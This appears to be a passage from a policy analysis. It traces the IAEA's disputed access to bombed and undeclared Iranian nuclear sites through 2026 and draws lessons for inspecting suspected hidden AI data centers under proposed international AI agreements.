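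Snapback had been the deal's main penalty for refusing access, and the Europeans could use it only once. On September 9, 2026, the Board turned to its remaining option and voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says this was the first such report in 20 years, and that the Board made it because Iran had failed to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any resolution. Because the sanctions had been restored and the plants bombed, Iran had less to lose by refusing access than it had in 2015.

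### The 2026 war and the Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The attacks killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had banned foreign inspections of military sites in 2015. The agency stopped all field work in Iran that month because of the fighting, as Grossi told the Board in June (IAEA (2026)). Field work resumed at the start of June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

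On June 17, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that Pakistan had helped to negotiate. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces its 14 paragraphs. In paragraph 8, the two governments agreed to negotiate how to deal with Iran's enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. In paragraph 9, Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program until a final deal, which the parties hoped to reach within 60 days. No paragraph gives inspectors access to a particular site or mentions undeclared sites.

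The United States and Iran soon gave different accounts of plans for inspections. On June 22, after talks in Switzerland, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would let inspectors return, which he called "a major milestone". The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections of the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on June 24 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, put inspections off until the final agreement. The same day, Grossi said that they "will indeed take place" and that he and Iran would soon work out dates, procedures and places.

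The memorandum's text supports Iran on the timing, because paragraph 8 leaves the method for dealing with the uranium to later negotiation. It also supports Grossi on the eventual need for access, because nobody can supervise the dilution of uranium without going to it. Vance's claim has no basis in the text, though Iranian negotiators may have said something more encouraging in private. The two sides had also told their publics different things in 2015, but the IAEA could then point to a written procedure, which the memorandum lacked.

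In their memorandum, the two governments froze a situation in which Iran was refusing inspections, but they could not suspend the rights of the IAEA, which was not a party. A Fortune article, Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, was therefore only partly right to argue that the memorandum excused Iran's treaty violations until a final deal.

Paragraph 7 was a bigger threat to the inquiry into undeclared sites. It committed the United States to ending the IAEA Board's resolutions, along with sanctions, on a schedule in the final deal. Those resolutions contain the Board's demands for answers about Varamin and Turquzabad. The United States has only one of the Board's 35 votes, but the Board had already closed one unfinished inquiry as part of a wider bargain, in December 2015.

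None of this took effect. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Iran suspended the memorandum in July after more American strikes, according to Pakistan Today's *Iran–US Diplomacy Crumbles as Crisis Nears the Brink* (2026). China Daily's *US-Iran pact expires with no breakthrough* (2026) reported that the 60 days ran out on August 17 without a final deal.

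### How a declared site can close

Inspectors can visit a declared plant without suspecting wrongdoing, and their seals and cameras monitor it between visits. The IAEA calls the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." The Associated Press reported that, under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month.

By November 2026, inspectors had not checked Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium for 17 months. They did not know how much of it the bombs had buried or scattered, or whether Iran had moved the rest. New seals and cameras could not show what had happened during those months. Inspectors would have to find and measure everything again, and then judge Iran's explanation for whatever was missing.

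Iran is still legally required to give inspectors routine access to the bombed plants, whereas an undeclared site would need a special inspection. But if Iran refuses, the remedy in both cases is a report to the Board and then to a divided Security Council. Nobody can enforce the right to routine access, so inspectors are no more able to enter the plants than they would be without it.

Inspectors have never had access to the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the IAEA arranged to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, according to Reuters. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. By February 2026, Iran had buried all three entrances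 to the underground part of the Isfahan complex (Delrue (2026), *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*).

Declaring a plant does little to help inspectors if they cannot find it. An older rule, modified Code 3.1, might have given them more time, because it requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the rule in 2021, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend it unilaterally.

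The sites now differ in what inspectors know about them, but not much in whether they can enter:

| Site | Does the IAEA know where it is? | Does it know what is inside? | Latest known inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant (declared, undamaged) | Yes | Yes | September 12–15, 2026 |
| Bombed enrichment plants (declared) | Yes | Only up to June 2025 | Before the strikes of June 2025 |
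| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (declared) | Not exactly | No | None |
| Taleghan 2 at Parchin (undeclared) | Yes | No | None |

Grossi told the Board that Bushehr was the only site his staff had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Bushehr is one of the less worrying sites because its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 percent.

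### Parchin as a target

Taleghan 2 is the hall at Parchin where, according to Israeli officials, Iran once kept an explosives chamber and a flash X-ray machine. Israel bombed it on October 25, 2024, but not in June 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran rebuilding at nuclear site with alleged weapons past, think tank says* (2025). Satellite images have recorded what Iran did there, and The Independent's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding key military sites amid US tensions* dates many of them:

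| Date of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| November 6, 2024 | Apparent reconstruction, 12 days after the strike |
| October 12, 2025 | The skeleton of a new building and two smaller structures |
| November 14, 2025 | What appears to be a metal roof |
| December 13, 2025 | The building partly covered |
| February 16, 2026 | The building completely hidden, under what experts believe is concrete |
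| June 12, 2026 | Holes from a later strike, filled with dirt |
| September 13, 2026 | Reconstruction, with more blast protection |

The later strike must have happened between mid-February and mid-June 2026, so it was probably part of the war. Outlook India's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes* attributes it to the United States, while The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* says Israel has attacked the hall at least twice since 2024.

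Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security saw a long cylinder inside the new building before the roof hid it. They called it a possible explosives containment vessel in *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High-Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2*, but acknowledged that they could not fully determine what it was from images alone. It measured about 36 meters by 12, according to Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025), which would give it about 13 times the volume of the chamber that Iran allegedly installed in Taleghan 1. Kelley, the weapons engineer who criticized the earlier allegations, doubted that Iran could make even the smaller one. The object could be part of the building, or a vessel too lightly built to contain large explosions.

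Iran has worked hard to protect the site, whatever its purpose. In January 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a concrete "sarcophagus" over the main building and piles of earth that workers would probably use to bury it. Iran had also reactivated an abandoned anti-aircraft position nearby and built two more, according to a second Institute for Science and International Security (2026) report that month. These measures are good evidence that Iran values the site, but a government might also protect an ordinary weapons laboratory that Israel had already bombed.

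Repairs continued after the June memorandum. *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (Crissy, 2026) contrasted the repairs with Iran's promise to freeze its nuclear program. Whether the repairs broke that promise depends on whether the hall is part of the program. The memorandum did not define "nuclear program", and Iran denies having done nuclear weapons work. An inspection could help settle the question, but the IAEA would have to request a special inspection because Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol.

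### What bombing does to evidence

Bombing removed some of the evidence at Taleghan 2 and gave Iran an ordinary reason to remove the rest. The timing of the work at Taleghan 1 in 2012 was suspicious, but clearing rubble and pouring a new floor is normal after an air strike. During part of the rebuilding, a temporary cover hid the site of Taleghan 2, and analysts can no longer tell whether Iran wanted to hide it from inspectors or from bombers.

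Uranium particles can remain after a site is bombed and cleaned up, as they did at Dair Alzour in Syria, but the bombing there also let Syria blame the particles on the attacker's missiles. Inspectors might still find no uranium in the rubble at Taleghan 2, because much of the suspected work there involved none.

The enrichment plants present the opposite problem, because uranium is scattered through soil, dust and broken pipes. Inspectors will find it there, but they also need to account for the total. Grossi estimated that the 440.9 kilograms could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further, or about 44 kilograms per bomb. If inspectors recovered and measured 90 percent of the stock, the missing 10 percent would be about one bomb's worth, and they might not be able to determine whether it was lost in the rubble or removed before the strikes.

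Strikes can also lead Iran to move its nuclear work to other sites. By July 2026, satellite images showed repairs at Parchin and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz itself, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. If Iran rebuilds its program away from the old plants, the IAEA's records of those plants will do little to help inspectors find it.

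### Would inspectors help the next attacker?

Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to ensure that nothing it learns is "disclosed, misused or exploited".

There is little evidence that inspections gave away the targets of past strikes. Israel bombed Taleghan 2 although inspectors had apparently never been inside, so keeping them out did not protect it. The IAEA could not have given anyone the location of the Isfahan plant, because it still does not know exactly where the plant is, although the timing seems to support Iran's case, since the bombing started a day after Iran declared the plant. Foreign governments had also known about Natanz and Fordow for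 years before the strikes.

The argument is much stronger when applied to a future strike. Inspectors at the bombed plants would learn which halls survived and where the enriched uranium is, the two things an attacker would most like to know. The agency's confidentiality rules offer Iran limited reassurance. The United States sits on the Board that receives Grossi's reports, and reporters from the Associated Press and Reuters saw the confidential November report on the day it went to member states. Iran also knows that the IAEA's papers can leak, because it obtained some of them itself.

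The IAEA could report how much uranium it had verified without publishing the location. That would help, but its inspectors would still know the location, and Iran would have to trust each of them to keep it secret.

The threat of bombing also makes a refusal harder to interpret, because an innocent Iran would have good reason to hide its uranium from the United States and Israel, and so would behave much like a guilty one. As an invented example, suppose that in peacetime a state with a secret weapons program refuses 80 percent of requests for access and an innocent state refuses 20 percent. A refusal would then raise a 30 percent suspicion of a secret program to 63 percent. If both states expect to be bombed, the guilty one might refuse 90 percent of requests and the innocent one 70 percent, and a refusal would raise the suspicion only to about 36 percent.

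### Are there rules for a bombed site?

Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, has argued that inspectors cannot visit the damaged facilities until a protocol for wartime inspections is approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Najafi told the Board in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible". In November he said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). At the end of that month, Eslami added that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it demands access, as Benari (2026) reported in *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*.

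*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) replied that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", and attributed this position to Grossi. The United States, Britain, France and Germany also said there was "no current technical reason" keeping inspectors from the sites. The IAEA says it can return at short notice.

Iran is right that its safeguards agreement has no special procedure for entering a bombed plant, and unexploded bombs or unstable tunnels would be good reasons to agree on one. But Article 68 of the agreement requires Iran to report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and Iran could write such a report without letting anyone into a tunnel. Iran also created some of the physical obstacles at Isfahan by burying the tunnel entrances.

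The demand for a condemnation is weaker still, because nothing in the agreement makes access depend on one. In June 2026, after a drone strike on a power plant in the United Arab Emirates, Grossi called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable". Eslami presumably wants him to name the countries that bombed Iran, which he did not do.

The Western reply is also incomplete, because "no technical reason" addresses whether inspectors can enter safely but not whether their findings will lead to another strike.

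### Proposals for restoring access

The proposals made in 2026 concentrate on the bombed plants and the missing uranium:

| Proposal | Bombed declared sites | Undeclared and military sites |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Access as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, under a new protocol | No offer |
| US-Iran memorandum | IAEA supervision while Iran dilutes its uranium, on terms still to be agreed | Not mentioned; the Board's resolutions would end |
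| IAEA | Return through "technical and gradual measures" | Iran should resolve the old questions |
| European Union | New declarations and inspections at once | Iran should apply and ratify the Additional Protocol |
| Arms Control Association | Return as soon as possible | Additional Protocol, possibly with a deadline for Iran's replies |

It makes sense to start with the uranium, because 440 kilograms of it are more dangerous than the remains of a program that ended two decades ago. But a deal limited to declared sites would leave out Taleghan 2 and any new workshop where Iran might have taken the uranium. The Additional Protocol would give inspectors a way to gain access to both.

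The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggests a clear time limit for Iran to respond to requests for access to sites and information. Such a limit could close a gap in the JCPOA, which set no deadline for Iran's first answers.

A time limit would not make Iran less afraid of an attack. A promise not to bomb sites that Iran opens to inspectors might, but the United States and Iran had already promised in the June memorandum not to attack each other at all, and they were fighting again within two weeks.

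## What do Iran's access disputes imply for suspected undeclared AI data centers?

Several researchers have proposed international limits on the most powerful AI systems. A government could follow such limits at its declared sites while breaking them at an undeclared one, which is the problem the IAEA faced in Iran. Iran's record suggests that inspectors could confirm the existence of a large hidden data center more easily than they could confirm explosives work at Parchin, but would find it harder to learn what the center's computers had done. Getting permission to enter could also be harder than it was in Iran, since the main suspects would probably be the United States and China.

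### Why an AI agreement would have to find hidden computing

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers through a huge number of calculations. They train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips in a data center, which supplies the chips with power and cooling. Most proposed AI agreements focus on the chips because they are easier to count and control than data or ideas.

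*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to verify both that operators use their declared computing as they claim and that nobody has undeclared computing, including hidden data centers. The IAEA makes the same distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they will monitor only what governments choose to show them.

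No comparable inspection regime appears to exist for AI data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) described the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own computing, and none had an independent technical way to check the figures.

### How the proposed inspections would work

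*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an early sketch of a system in which states would declare the location and serial number of every advanced AI chip, and inspectors would visit suspicious sites that were not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts 10 methods by whether they need the suspected state's consent. Satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no consent. Data center inspections require it, as inspections in Iran did.

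The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. States would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

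Two proposals would change how an inspection starts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in those data could automatically trigger an inspection.

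| Proposal | Ways to find a hidden site | Who could start an inspection | Notice | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Satellites, equipment purchases, human sources | Left open | Short; no number of hours | Ways of checking chips without exposing data, still to be developed |
| Scher and colleagues | Satellites, power use, chip sales, interviews, whistleblowers | Any member may ask; the United States and China must both agree | 24 hours after they agree | Inspectors acceptable to both sides, who pass on only relevant findings |
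| Scher | Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Perhaps an international judge whom the host has accepted | Short; no number of hours | International control, to prevent overreach |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Grid data, chip exports, cloud use | A member state or an automatic alarm | Not specified | Not specified |

Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also includes challenge inspections, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. The proposal combines satellites, aircraft and power monitoring with interviews and whistleblower protection to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals as a group focused more on controlling declared computing than on finding undeclared computing.

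### What outsiders can see

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs a strong grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Both are less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of buildings with the training times Scher and colleagues calculate.

| Cluster, in H100s | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
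|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants on a fairly small building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

A building for 10,000 chips might cover only 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers would stand out on a building that size, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have them. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

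Electricity records can show a load that stays high day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Investigators can also trace the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

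The concentrated supply chain for AI chips would give inspectors an advantage that nuclear inspectors never had. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The nuclear deal required Iran to get approval for nuclear-related imports through a special UN channel, which Baker considers the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. Enforcing a similar rule for AI chips would mean monitoring far fewer sellers.

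Even so, inspectors would probably first learn of a hidden data center from a tip. Baker counted four countries where the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after a war. Scher and colleagues also cite Iran as a case where governments' intelligence helped inspectors. An AI inspectorate would therefore share the IAEA's problem of having to act on information from rivals of the country under suspicion.

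### What would remain after 24 days

Baker compared the role of traces in AI and nuclear inspections. The comparisons below with the 24-day limit, Parchin's samples, the nuclear deal's voting rule and Iran's military sites are inferences from the Iranian record.

Uranium particles survived at Varamin for 16 years after Iran demolished most of the plant. Baker saw "no obvious analogues for AI" to this kind of evidence. If an operator securely erases a disk, inspectors cannot recover the data. They would have to rely on the building, its power lines and its cooling system, along with other companies' records, such as electricity bills and equipment orders. In the case against Syria's reactor, too, the building's layout and pumps were better evidence than the uranium.

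Such evidence shows how much computing a site could do, but not what it was used for. Ansari points out that one cannot tell AI training from, for example, climate simulation by power use alone.

If an AI data center's operator had 24 days between a request for access and the visit, as Iran could have had under the nuclear deal, it could delete its records and copy a finished model within the first few days. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive.

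Moving the hardware would take longer. If 10,000 chips sit in servers of eight, a crew would have to remove 1,250 servers, or about 52 a day for 24 days. That is feasible, though satellite images might show the trucks. If a register listed the chips' serial numbers, the government would still have to explain where they were. Iran faced a similar question about the containers missing from Turquzabad and never gave the IAEA a satisfactory answer.

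An operator could hardly remove a 10-megawatt grid connection and cooling plant in 24 days without anyone noticing. An empty hall with that much power and cooling would be suspicious, but would not prove that anyone had trained a banned model there.

Delay could also give an AI operator time to finish the banned work. This risk did not arise at Parchin, where the suspected work was years old by the time inspectors asked to enter. According to the table, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete two banned training runs in 24 days, and one with 10,000 could complete about 20 runs.

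The 24 hours in the draft treaty are therefore a sensible choice. But that period begins only when the United States and China approve the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. The nuclear deal had a similar gap before its 24 days began. Scher and colleagues partly close this gap by giving an accused state five days to answer a formal concern.

During the 24 hours, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These exit checks are stricter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They can stop someone from driving chips out of the site, but not from sending files out over a network. The draft's inspection article does not mention network connections, which inspectors would need to monitor from the moment of the request.

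### Operator logs and Parchin's samples

At Parchin in 2015, Iranian technicians took the samples, but the IAEA supplied the kits and controlled the laboratory analysis. A data center's logs would be weaker evidence than those samples, because the operator's own machines produce them and a false entry can look exactly like a true one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop operators from rewriting such records. Devices on every cable into a data center would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive the codes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some codes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If the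 operator had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The codes would protect evidence after someone has collected it, as seals did for the Iranian swipes. At Parchin the weakest point came earlier, when Iran could influence what went into the bags. A cable that bypasses the device would create a similar weakness at a data center, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the building.

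Cankaya and colleagues' proposal does not cover hidden sites, where nobody would have installed these devices. At such a site, inspectors would have to check the operator's logs against outside records. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 280 megawatt-hours of electricity to complete a banned run. If the logs showed the machines idle during two weeks when the power company supplied that much, the operator would have to explain the difference.

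### Who could block an inspection

Under the draft treaty, the council that approves inspections would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. Either could therefore veto an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory. Iran had a weaker position under the nuclear deal, because the Western members could outvote it.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Their draft reverses that rule, so an inspection needs approval first. Inspectors could enter a suspect site in a third country if Washington and Beijing agreed, but they could not enter one in the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are, without that government's permission.

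Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and they expect each to check on the other with its own spies and satellites. They are probably right that neither would sign a treaty that let others outvote it. But the draft would require a country to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which suggests a compromise. If each power could demand a few of the other's 20 without a vote, neither could block every request, and the limit would still prevent harassment.

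Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments do not demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, so an alarm in the monitoring data should start one automatically. This would spare governments from having to make an accusation, but it would not guarantee access. The IAEA made its own requests for Varamin and "Marivan" and still waited seven months to get in.

Automatic alarms could also use up the inspections quickly. If a hypothetical country had 3,000 data centers of a suspicious size and the alarm wrongly flagged 1 percent of them in a year, the 30 false alarms alone would exceed the draft's limit of 20 inspections.

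### Military data centers

The draft treaty's inspection article does not mention military sites, let alone exempt them. A defense ministry would want to protect the intelligence data, weapons designs and AI models on its computers, and perhaps the amount of computing power it has. Scher and colleagues note that other agreements might treat AI data centers in general as military facilities. If that label kept inspectors out, it would create the same problem Iran caused by calling Parchin a military site.

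Checking a military base for hidden chips could still be easier than checking Parchin. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster above the size limit is a violation whatever its owner uses it for, much as undeclared uranium is under a safeguards agreement. Inspectors would only need to check whether the chips are there, so they would not have to read any data.

Inspectors could begin outside by estimating how much power and cooling the building can handle. If it could not support a cluster of the size they suspected, they could leave. Otherwise they would ask for several months of electricity records, since the operator could switch everything off for the visit. If doubts remained, they would go in. Scher and colleagues point out that server racks and cooling equipment make a large data center easy to recognize from the inside. The host could turn off screens and cover unrelated equipment while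 inspectors counted the AI chips and compared a random sample of serial numbers with the register. Inspectors would copy no data and connect nothing to the machines.

A check limited to chips and power works for clusters of 1,000 chips or more. Sixteen H100s need only about 16 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building, so inspectors would have to search the building room by room. The check would also not be enough at a declared military supercomputer, where inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating.

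Governments have agreed to give up some comparable secrets. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each got the same information in return, and Iran had no such exchange with the countries that suspected it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from nuclear inspections is the number of legitimate sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centers worldwide at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly cover the sites above 10 megawatts, though there are probably more of them now. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting the chips in large data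 centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, as a share of the world economy.

AI inspectors would also have to learn faster than chemical weapons inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical weapons procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also write that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate might therefore struggle to hire people who could recognize a violation.

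Commercial secrets would complicate inspections more than they did in Iran, where the state ran the disputed sites. A private data center may hold an AI model worth billions of dollars, along with the data of many customers unconnected to the suspected activity. Counting chips would expose little of this, but reviewing the code or training data could expose a lot.

The most important difference is that neither the United States nor China would face the kind of pressure that the nuclear deal put on Iran. Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions on Iran because Iran had no veto in the Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes, and other countries depend heavily on trade with them.

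On the other hand, the United States and China could inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the arrangement lasted 13 years. Each government knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, the other could obstruct its own. The treaty is a better precedent than Iran for inspections between the United States and China. Iran is the better precedent for inspecting a smaller country that both of them suspect.

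A smaller country would have reason to worry about the draft treaty's rules on force. Members may use cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort against anyone building superintelligent AI, and Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent. The draft also requires the treaty's technical staff to give the United States and China all inspection results. A government that let inspectors in might therefore be helping a future attacker choose targets. Iran made the same complaint about the IAEA in 2026.

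Iraq let inspectors in everywhere in 2002 under threat of war, but Iran closed its most important plants to them after the bombing began. An agreement that relies on both inspections and air strikes may give inspectors good access only until the first strike.

### Can inspections keep up as the threshold falls?

Critics can object that inspections will become less effective over time. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on computing will miss more and more. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would need fewer than 50 after three years. The site would shrink until satellites could no longer distinguish it from other buildings.

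Undeclared computing is already harder to find when it is used for research than for large training runs. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new techniques behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself, to slow the fall in the threshold. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for governments to interview and for whistleblowers to matter. But inspectors would then be looking for ideas rather than buildings, and the IAEA's experience with computer modeling of bombs suggests that ideas are much harder to inspect. Anything inspectors did learn would probably come from people and documents.

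Another reply is to start with the largest sites. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues also outline a phased plan for finding them. Authorities would locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take about two years, well past the 120-day deadline. Because a few large sites hold most of the chips, inspectors would quickly cover most of the world's AI computing. This is a sensible order, but it does not answer the objection, because a small cluster could still do the banned training once the computing required had fallen far enough.

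Tracking chips from the factory is the strongest reply. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the agreement. Lowering the threshold does not make tracking much harder, because a register records each chip regardless of the size of its cluster. Tracking would not cover ordinary consumer hardware, which might eventually be powerful enough to matter.

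The older chips would remain a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 chips, divided into clusters of 100, would fill 1,000 sites with nothing distinctive on the outside. Checking them all would take 50 years at 20 inspections a year, so inspectors would need good tips about which ones to visit.
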